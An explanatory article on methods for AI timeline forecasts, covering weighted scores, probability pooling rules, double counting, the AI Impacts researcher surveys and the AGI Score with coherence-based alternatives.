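# Weighting expert estimates in AI timeline forecasts: how the weights are chosen and how overlapping evidence is counted twice

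## What a weighted score says, and what it does not

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which surveys of AI researchers use to mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, divide the quantitative methods into expert surveys, prediction markets and forecasting platforms, models that project trends in computing power, and extrapolation from measured performance. Language models drafted most of the review, the researchers checked it, and the research organisation RAND published it. The dates vary with the method and even more with the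 definition. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the criteria for AGI are easier to meet, the median was about 2033 in early 2026.

Most of these forecasts rely on somebody's judgement at some point. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from people with relevant knowledge. Sarma and colleagues list several of its known weaknesses in this field: a change of wording can shift the answers by decades, people who work on AI may be more hopeful about it than others, and no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

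A forecaster can ask experts directly for a date, but many prefer to build the forecast from parts. These may be separate domains of work, competing models of how AI will progress, or the opinions of several people. The forecaster gives each part a number and a weight, then adds up the weighted numbers. (Some multiply the numbers instead.) The practice has no settled name or standard method. The sum often looks like a probability, but whether it is one depends on what the parts and weights represent.

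### Four domains and one score

Suppose a panel gives four feasibility estimates, each the probability that AI can do the tasks in a stated domain by 2035. The numbers are fictitious.

| Domain | Feasibility estimate | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Research | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Social tasks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Robotics | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.73 |

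The weighted score is the sum of the domain estimates, each multiplied by its weight, with weights that add to one. Here it is 0.73.

The score of 0.73 is an expected share, the portion of the total weight that AI will have achieved on average in 2035. In a hundred equally likely versions of that year, AI would be able to do the coding tasks in ninety, the research tasks in seventy, and so on down the table. Each version's total is the sum of the weights of the domains where AI succeeds. A version with only coding and research totals 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and a version with all four domains totals 1. The average of the hundred totals is 0.73, though no single version can total 0.73 because the weights always add up to whole tenths.

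The probability that AI succeeds in all four domains is a joint probability, and it needs a different calculation from the weighted score. If the four outcomes are independent, so that news about one leaves the chances of the others unchanged, the joint probability is the product 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.15. A reader who sees "73%" next to "human-level AI by 2035" may well mistake it for this joint probability.

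Progress in different domains is unlikely to be independent, because the same chips and training methods drive several of them at once. Two outcomes or estimates are dependent when learning one should change what we expect of the other. Suppose AI has a 0.9 chance of being able to code and a 0.7 chance of being able to do research, and that it cannot do research unless it can code. If we learn that it can code, the chance that it can do research rises from 0.7 to 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. The chance that it can do both is 0.7, but multiplying the two original chances as if they were independent gives 0.63.

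Dependence between the domains can raise the joint probability of all four to at most 0.4, because AI cannot succeed in every domain more often than it succeeds in robotics. It reaches 0.4 if every version of 2035 with capable robots also has the other three abilities. Dependence can also lower the joint probability to zero. If AI masters social tasks only in versions 1 to 60 and robotics only in versions 61 to 100, both estimates hold, but no version has both abilities. In general, the lower limit is the sum of the estimates minus one less than their number, or zero if that is negative; here 2.6 − 3 is negative. A joint probability of zero may seem unlikely, but the four estimates do not rule it out.

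The weighted score is 0.73 in all of these arrangements. In the nested one, forty versions score 1, twenty score 0.9, ten score 0.7, twenty score 0.4 and ten score 0, which averages to 0.73. The dependence between the things averaged does not affect their average, so nobody can recover that dependence from the score. Two panels could disagree completely about whether progress in AI is general or piecemeal and still publish the same figure.

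The same gap appears when the question is whether AI succeeds in at least one domain. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives an example with two events whose probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The chance that at least one occurs is 0.80 if one event contains the other, 0.86 if they are independent, and 1 if they overlap as little as possible. For the four domains, the chance of at least one success ranges from 0.9 to 1.

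The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a 2008 manual for people who build country rankings and similar indices, points out that in a weighted sum, a surplus in one dimension can offset a deficit in another. The weights then determine how large a gain in one domain offsets a given loss in another, although the people who set them usually think of them as measures of importance. In the example, raising coding from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.04 to the score, and lowering robotics from 0.4 to 0 removes 0.04. The score stays at 0.73, but the chance of succeeding in all four domains is now zero. Multiplying the estimates instead of adding them, with each raised to the power of its weight, reduces this effect. It gives 0.71 for the original table and 0 for the altered one, but 0.71 is still not the probability of succeeding in all four domains.

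### Importance, credence and trust

The 0.4 beside coding is an importance weight, a number that sets how much a domain counts towards the total score. It expresses a judgement about how much the domain should matter, so no discovery about AI could show it to be wrong. The European Commission manual says that weights "are essentially value judgements", whatever technique is used to set them. This is also true of equal weights. If an index has three entries on coding and one on robotics, weighting the entries equally gives coding three times the influence of robotics.

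People who build indices can choose weights in several ways. They can derive them from the statistics of the data, or give experts a budget of points to spread over the entries, which according to the manual works for up to ten or twelve entries. They can also give more weight to whatever has the best data, at the risk of favouring what is easy to measure. In AI, that would probably favour coding, where a program either passes its tests or fails them, over social tasks. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* recommends expert elicitation, where appropriate, to determine the relative importance of dimensions. But a robotics engineer may know better than anyone when a machine will be able to clean a kitchen and still have no special authority on how much that task should count in a definition of human-level AI.

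A credence weight answers a factual question, because it is the probability that a model or hypothesis is the right one to use. Suppose the four rows of the table are now rival models of AI progress, which put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and a forecaster thinks they are right with probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.73 as before, but here it is the probability of AGI by 2035, because it adds up the chance of AGI over every case that might hold. This requires exactly one of the models to be right. If all four could be wrong, weights on the four that add to one leave out that possibility.

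A trust weight is how much one expert, or one finished forecast, counts in a combined forecast. A good past record is a reason for a high weight, and so is information that nobody else on the panel has. The weight need not be the probability that the expert is right. Two careful forecasters can give 0.9 and 0.6 for the same event because they have seen different evidence, without either having made a mistake. Averaging their answers as though one of them had to be wrong would misdescribe why they differ, even if the average turned out to be useful.

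### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

A forecaster who has several probabilities for one event must choose a rule for combining them. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes two rules as by far the most studied, the linear pool and the logarithmic pool. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1.

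Suppose the four rows of the table are now four experts' probabilities of AGI by 2035, and the weights are trust weights. The linear pool gives 0.73. For the geometric mean, we first convert the probabilities to odds of 9, 2.33, 1.5 and 0.67. The weighted sum of their natural logarithms is 1.17, which converts back to odds of 3.23 to 1, or a probability of 0.76.

A difference of three points is small, but it grows when an expert's probability is near 0 or 1. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers somebody who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and does not know which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds (the logarithmic pool) gives 3.2%. If the second expert's estimate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this responsiveness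 in favour of the logarithmic pool, on the ground that an expert's very low probability deserves to be taken seriously. The forum post favours the linear pool. The disagreement is partly about how far to trust very low probabilities, since the linear pool discards most of an expert's strong evidence for 0.1%, but the geometric mean lets one overconfident expert's error dominate the forecast.

Averaging log-odds also gives the same answer whether the group pools before or after updating on a new result, provided all the experts agree on how strongly the result bears on the question. Each expert's log-odds then shift by the same amount, so the average shifts by that amount too. The linear pool lacks this property.

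According to Tammet and colleagues, no rule is best in general, because each is exact under its own assumptions about where the reports come from. They compare the rules on reports of 0.3 and 0.8. The weighted average gives 0.55 with equal weights, and it is exact if the two numbers belong to alternative cases, only one of which applies. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.57. It is exact when both reports repeat the same evidence, and also when both sources exaggerate by doubling their log-odds, for example by reporting 16 to 1 when the evidence warrants 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 0.63, which is exact if the sources started from even odds and then saw independent evidence. All three results are above one half, so a test that only checks whether the forecast leaned the right way would score them the same.

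These results come from derivations and from simulations in which the researchers fixed the relation between the sources themselves. They establish which rule suits which relation, but not which relation holds among AI experts. Identical evidence is also a weaker reason to prefer the geometric mean than it might appear, because two well-calibrated experts with exactly the same evidence would report the same number, and the linear pool would return that number too. In the forum post's example, a person has a good case for averaging probabilities if they think one expert is right and the other simply wrong, but not if they think both hold a piece of the truth.

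### Coding under two names

Double counting means counting the same evidence, or the same underlying ability, as two separate items. Suppose the panel's list has a fifth row, "software engineering", which covers the same tasks as "coding" and has the same estimate of 0.9 and the same raw weight of 0.4. The raw weights now add to 1.4, so the forecaster divides each by 1.4 to bring the total back to one. Coding under its two names then holds 57% of the weight, up from 40%, and the weighted score rises from 0.73 to 1.09 ÷ 1.4 = 0.78. The European Commission manual describes the same fault in composite indices, where a dimension measured by two indicators gets the sum of their weights.

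The independent product instead falls from 0.15 to 0.14, because it gains an extra factor of 0.9. Nothing about the future has changed in either case. The correct extra factor is 1, because an AI that can do the coding tasks can certainly do the same tasks under another name.

The two errors differ in direction because only the weighted score is an average. An extra copy of an item pulls an average towards that item's value, so a second copy of coding, at 0.9, raises the score of 0.73. In a product, an extra factor below 1 always makes the result smaller, however high the factor is. A duplicate with estimate p and raw weight w changes a weighted score S by w(p − S) ÷ (1 + w), which is positive if p is above S and negative if p is below it. The other rows in the table are all below 0.73, so a second copy of any of them would lower the score.

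| Duplicated row | Weighted score | Independent product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Coding | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Research | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Social tasks | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Robotics | 0.70 | 0.06 |

Robotics has the smallest weight, but its duplicate reduces the product the most, by more than half. The product doesn't use importance weights, so a domain that barely affects the score can determine the joint probability.

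Dividing the original weight between the two names, 0.2 each, brings the score back to 0.73. It does not correct the product, for which the forecaster has to estimate how likely the second success is given the first. Merging the two rows corrects both the score and the product.

Experts can also duplicate each other's evidence. Suppose two experts start from even odds and both arrive at 0.8. If they saw independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, or 0.94, which Tammet and colleagues show is the correct answer. If they read only the same benchmark results, the answer should stay at 0.8, and both averaging rules leave it there. On a larger panel, however, the second reader of those results pulls the average towards 0.8, just as the second coding row pulls the score towards 0.9. Most real cases lie between full overlap and none, and need formulas that account for the degree of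 dependence.

Partial overlap between domains is harder to judge than a plain duplicate. People who build indices often test for it by checking whether two indicators rise and fall together, then drop one or reduce its weight. The European Commission manual warns against doing this mechanically. In an index of countries' readiness for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but arguably they captured different aspects of adoption and each deserved its full weight. Estimates for coding and research may likewise move together with every new model, because the same advances lift both. As long as the tasks are different and both matter, this correlation does not justify cutting the importance weight of either, but it is a reason not to multiply 0.9 by 0.7 as though the two were independent.

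## Task by task or all at once: the surveys of AI researchers

A forecast of when AI will be able to do every task doesn't need to weight the tasks by importance. The date for the whole list is the date when AI can do the last task, however unimportant that task is. The largest surveys of AI researchers can be used to check whether researchers' answers follow this rule, because respondents gave dates for individual tasks as well as for all tasks together.

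AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest round, from October 2023. The researchers looked for the address of everyone who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would have no special reason to reply.

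### What the respondents had to date

Grace and colleagues drew up 39 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a good high-school history essay, building a payment website from scratch, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and running a five-kilometre race as a two-legged robot. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if it chose not to. Each respondent estimated when four of the tasks would become feasible, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

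The HLMI question, about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, received 1,714 answers. Respondents were asked to assume that science continues without major disruption, to ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what businesses adopt.

Another 774 respondents estimated when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They first estimated when four occupations would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation they expected to be among the last and estimated its date, and finally gave a date for all occupations. AI Impacts' results page, which the forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces, shows that the two questions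 went to different people. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a large difference between the two dates is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups.

### From three points to one date

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half said how many years it would take for the chance of AI reaching the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that AI would reach it within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 for HLMI, because an earlier survey used 40 by mistake and AI Impacts kept it for consistency). Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which produced a smooth curve rising from zero towards 100%. They then averaged the curves, giving every respondent equal weight.

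This is a linear pool with equal trust weights. The 2047 date for HLMI is the year the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the middle respondent's answer. If one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, though neither thinks the odds are even.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement calls. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually misses at least one of the three points. It also eventually approaches a probability of 100%, which misrepresents a respondent who thinks that AI may never reach the milestone. Grace and colleagues entered answers such as "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference to the results.

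The estimates depended heavily on the form of the question. Respondents given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and got a combined answer of 24 years. If they had used only one form, the headline year would have been 2040 or 2057. Counting every respondent equally has a similar effect, because each group's weight then depends on how many of its members reply. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

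### The slowest task on the list

If T₁ to Tₙ are the dates at which AI can first do tasks 1 to n, it can do all of them by the latest of these dates, max(T₁, …, Tₙ). The chance that AI can do all the tasks by a given year is therefore no higher than the chance for the least likely task, which was robotics among the four domains. So the 50% date for the whole set cannot be earlier than the 50% date for any single task. If every respondent gives the whole set a chance no higher than that of each task, the average chance for the set is also no higher than the average for each task.

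In the 2023 survey, 33 of the 39 tasks had 50% dates within ten years. The other six are listed below with the two questions that asked about everything at once. Calendar years are counted from 2023.

| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
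| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 22 | 2045 |
| **HLMI (every task)** | **24** | **2047** |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |
| **Full automation of labour (every occupation)** | **93** | **2116** |

The forecast for the mathematics problem breaks the rule by three years. The averaged forecasts give an even chance that machines will do every task by 2047, but a less than even chance that they will solve such a problem by then. The difference is small and, with only about 250 answers per task, could be noise. Whether it breaks the rule also depends on how one reads the definition of HLMI. Human workers do not routinely solve Millennium Prize problems, so a machine could arguably beat them at everything they do and still leave those problems unsolved.

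Without that item, the slowest task is proving publishable theorems, and the rule holds, but by only two years. By 2045 the chance for theorems is 50%, and the chances for writing a paper and wiring a house are at least as high. If the three were independent, the chance of all three would be between one eighth and one half. HLMI also includes every human task missing from the list, and it requires the machine to be cheaper than a person, whereas a task counts as feasible if a rich laboratory could manage it at any price. For HLMI to reach 50% by 2047, a machine that can prove new theorems would have to be able to do nearly everything else too.

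A researcher who expects one very general system to master the remaining tasks together could consistently believe that. But the changes from one survey to the next suggest that few respondents worked out their HLMI date from the tasks. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The standard deviation of these 32 changes was 2.0 years, so no single task's date can have moved by as much as 13 years. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) also compares the dates with those of 2016. Of the dates for 18 tasks, 15 had moved later and three earlier, while the HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier.

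Respondents may instead have judged the progress of AI as a whole, which would fit their answers to another survey question. Grace and colleagues asked them how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it, and extended that pace into the future. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

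If occupations consist of tasks, then machines that can do every task (HLMI) can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it could come sooner, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet in every survey, respondents have predicted full automation decades after HLMI. The gap first appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years and a 50% chance of automating all jobs within 120.

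| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts conducted its newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The response rate fell to 10%, and AI Impacts removed several hundred people invited by mistake. It also thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it finds respondents. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight of those 27 years are the time that passed between the two surveys, and the other 19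 come from changed expectations. The gap between tasks and occupations is the smallest so far, but according to Portfolio the researchers still cannot explain why it is so large.

Grace and colleagues list several possible explanations for the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts in the 2023 round. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who expected a war or a collapse would give later dates for full automation. This can hardly explain much of the gap by itself. The published figures for HLMI are 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between them gives about 30% by 2037. The figure for full automation by 2037 is 10%. For disruption alone to account for the difference, respondents would have to believe there is at least a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science within fourteen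 years.

Respondents may also have read the two definitions differently. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task", or that they may estimate when machines will be adopted, despite being told to consider only feasibility. The survey contains some evidence against the first suggestion. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), and no manual trade was among the five most common categories. They also expected AI to be able to wire a house before it could prove publishable theorems. The second suggestion is harder to test, though it would have to account for a delay of several decades.

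The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to think about a surgeon and an AI researcher, and then think of an occupation that would be automated later than most. The HLMI question had no such preparation, so somebody who dates "every task" from a general sense of how fast AI is progressing may never think of the tasks that are hardest to automate. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of the respondents the occupation questions before the HLMI question.

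None of this settles which date is better. The full-automation date satisfies the slowest-task rule, but so would any date late enough, and it has been erratic, moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier within about a year. Most people who quote the survey use only the HLMI date, which gives the full-automation date a weight of zero. Grace (2022), presenting the previous round in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, acknowledged that its headline date "biasedly" left out the answers on full automation. Giving those answers any weight would have moved the date later. There is also no neutral way to choose the weight. Counting each respondent equally would give HLMI 69% of the weight in 2023, but only because AI Impacts chose to ask more people that question.

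### Ninety per cent of tasks, hours or wages

A survey can avoid depending on the slowest task by asking when AI will be able to do a given share of human work. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked this at three AI conferences in 2018, defining human tasks as everything that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts gave an even chance of 90% in 25 years and of 99% in 50. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes as long as going from 21.5% to 90%, which shows how much a date for "every task" depends on the few that take longest to automate.

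These answers are also hard to reconcile with the survey that AI Impacts had run two years earlier. Its respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents did not expect machines to do even 99% of paid tasks until 2068. The comparison is rough because the samples and wording differ. Answers also varied by conference. People at the meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences.

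Asking when AI could do a share of human tasks, rather than every task, requires importance weights. "90% of human tasks" can mean 90% of the entries on a list, of the hours people work or of the wages they earn. If an imaginary firm has four tasks and AI can do all but the cleaning, AI can do 75% of the tasks by count, but its share by hours or wages depends on how much of each goes to cleaning.

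| Task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | AI can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering emails | 10 | $20 | $200 | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | 10 | $25 | $250 | Yes |
| Drafting contracts | 20 | $45 | $900 | Yes |
| Cleaning | 60 | $15 | $900 | No |

AI can do 75% of the tasks by number, 40% by hours and 60% by wages. The share by number is the easiest to distort, because it depends on how finely someone divides the work. If the list splits cleaning into floors, windows and bathrooms, the share by number falls from 75% to 50%, though the firm and the machines are the same. The shares by hours and wages don't change, because the three new entries add up to the same hours and wages as the one they replace.

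Of the other two measures, hours are a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know how much working time machines could take over, and wages for someone interested in the market value of that work. But wages are likely to change once machines can do a job, so a forecaster who weights by wages has to use wages from a particular date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' definition likewise fixes the list of tasks at those people are paid for today, which excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and occupations that don't yet exist.

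The three measures agree only when AI can do everything on the list, and they can differ even at a threshold of 99%. If AI can do all but one of a hundred tasks, the remaining task might be a rare laboratory procedure or the care of the elderly. In the second case, a large part of the workforce would still have its job.

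## Ten domains at 10% each: the AGI Score

Counting tasks, hours or wages ties a forecast to the jobs people do today, but a score can also weight mental abilities, regardless of what anyone pays for them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides those abilities into ten domains, each contributing up to ten percentage points to the AGI Score. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 57%.

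### How a system earns its points

The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it over decades by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. HLMI includes physical tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities, so a machine could score 100% without being able to fold laundry.

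Taking the domains from an existing theory makes it harder to choose ones that favor a particular system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can drop a domain after seeing the results without openly revising the definition. But the theory doesn't supply the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the domains equally "to prioritize breadth", and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

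The list of domains also affects the weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the AGI paper's 33 authors. Removing six physical or sensory abilities leaves ten, but these differ slightly from the ten in the AGI Score. The AGI Score merges McGrew's general and specialised knowledge into one domain and splits his single long-term memory ability into two, storing information and retrieving it.

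Because the AGI Score weights its domains equally, the way abilities are divided into domains also sets their weights. If McGrew's ten abilities counted for 10% each, knowledge would get 20% of the weight and long-term memory 10%, the reverse of the AGI Score. GPT-5 would score 64%, assuming it does equally well on both kinds of knowledge and its memory score is the average of its current two. The AGI Score's split of memory into two domains is defensible, because a system can be good at retrieving old facts but unable to store new ones.

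Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's ten points among narrower abilities. General knowledge has five areas worth two points each. In science, a system earns one point if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points if it is proficient in two or all three. A top mark in the American exams that secondary-school students take for university credit is enough to show proficiency, provided the system has not memorised the answers. For common sense, a system earns two points if it exceeds 85% on one test and 80% on another, and none otherwise, so a small improvement can add two points or nothing.

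Other domains divide their points unevenly. In reasoning, induction gets four points and planning gets one. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to assess by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and expect assessors' scores to differ somewhat.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
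| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** | **43** |

Neither model can store new information beyond the current session, so both score zero for long-term memory storage. In retrieval, both earn four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

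### From a score to a date

The AGI Score measures what a system can already do in each domain, whereas the numbers in the four-domain example were the chances that AI would succeed by 2035. A score of 57% is therefore not the probability of AGI by any date. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the score does not directly predict automation either.

To turn the score into a timeline, a forecaster has to assume how fast systems will gain the missing points. The simplest assumption is a constant pace. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line through the two scores reaches 95% in the second half of 2028 and 100% in early 2029. The domain scores give reasons to doubt that projection. Eleven of the 30 points came from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where only one point remains. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed contributed nothing to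 the rise, yet they account for 23 of the 43 missing points.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) consider what kind of advance would close each gap. They think ordinary research and engineering will be enough for most of them. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Memory storage is the exception, and they think it needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering.

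Adam Khoja, who is also an author of the AGI paper, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His median date is close to the straight-line date, but it depends on his judgement of when the memory breakthrough will come. A score above 95% requires more than five points in every domain, because five in one domain and ten in each of the others add up to exactly 95. The chance of passing 95% therefore cannot exceed the chance that memory storage passes five points. This is a milder form of the slowest-task rule from the surveys.

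Some of the points GPT-5 missed may reflect the choice of model more than the limits of AI. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models did this far less often. They also report that voice models from the start-up Sesame AI outperformed those of the leading companies. An estimate of what a well-funded laboratory could build might therefore have been higher than GPT-5's score even in 2025.

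The published scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models are clearly stronger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a capabilities index, which stood at 126 for GPT-4, 153 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But an overall index cannot show whether newer models still score zero on memory storage. In a later note to the essay by Khoja and Hiscott, Khoja writes that the latest models have made him more confident in his forecast, but he does not give their scores.

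Even a full set of domain scores would not show how well a system does a particular job. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that every step from a test result to a broader claim needs its own evidence. Companies advertised their legal research tools as free of made-up answers because of how they worked, but researchers later found that the tools gave made-up answers to more than 17% of queries. A forecaster predicting when AI will replace lawyers needs evidence about legal work as well as a date for reaching an AGI Score of 95%.

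### Nine full marks and a zero

The AGI Score is a weighted sum, so a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case, describe such a system as having a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

In practice, a model's strengths can partly make up for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people giving a model an entire codebase to read in each session, so that its working memory substitutes for the long-term memory it lacks. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. How far one ability can replace another therefore depends on the task, whereas in the AGI Score a point gained in one ability always offsets a point lost in another.

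Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of generalised means. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the calculation raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. A lower p gives low scores more influence. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and equals the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. For two domains scoring 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50, the harmonic mean is 40 and the lowest score is 25.

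Fourati's coherence-based measure averages Mₚ over p from −1 to 1, by dividing the area under the curve by the width of that range. The calculation starts from a total score of 58% for GPT-5, while Hendrycks and colleagues published 57%.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
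| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based measure | 7% | 24% |

The 16% for GPT-5 is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on that number. The published figure corresponds to one millionth of full marks, whereas 1% of full marks would give about 39%. The coherence-based measure is less sensitive to this choice, but it would still range from about 22% with a true zero to 36% with 1%.

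Fourati also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. The ordinary average rises by three points, to 61%. The coherence-based measure, by the same formula, rises from 24% to about 55%, and nearly all of this jump comes from removing the zero score for memory storage. Domains have no fixed weight in this measure, and a domain affects it most when its score is far below the others. A forecaster extrapolating the measure would see slow progress until somebody solved memory storage, and then a sudden jump.

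As evidence for the lower figure, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a collection of hard reasoning questions. This support is weak because GPT-5.1's scores on Fourati's own list of 17 benchmarks range from 1% to 94%, so someone defending a different total could also find a test that matches it.

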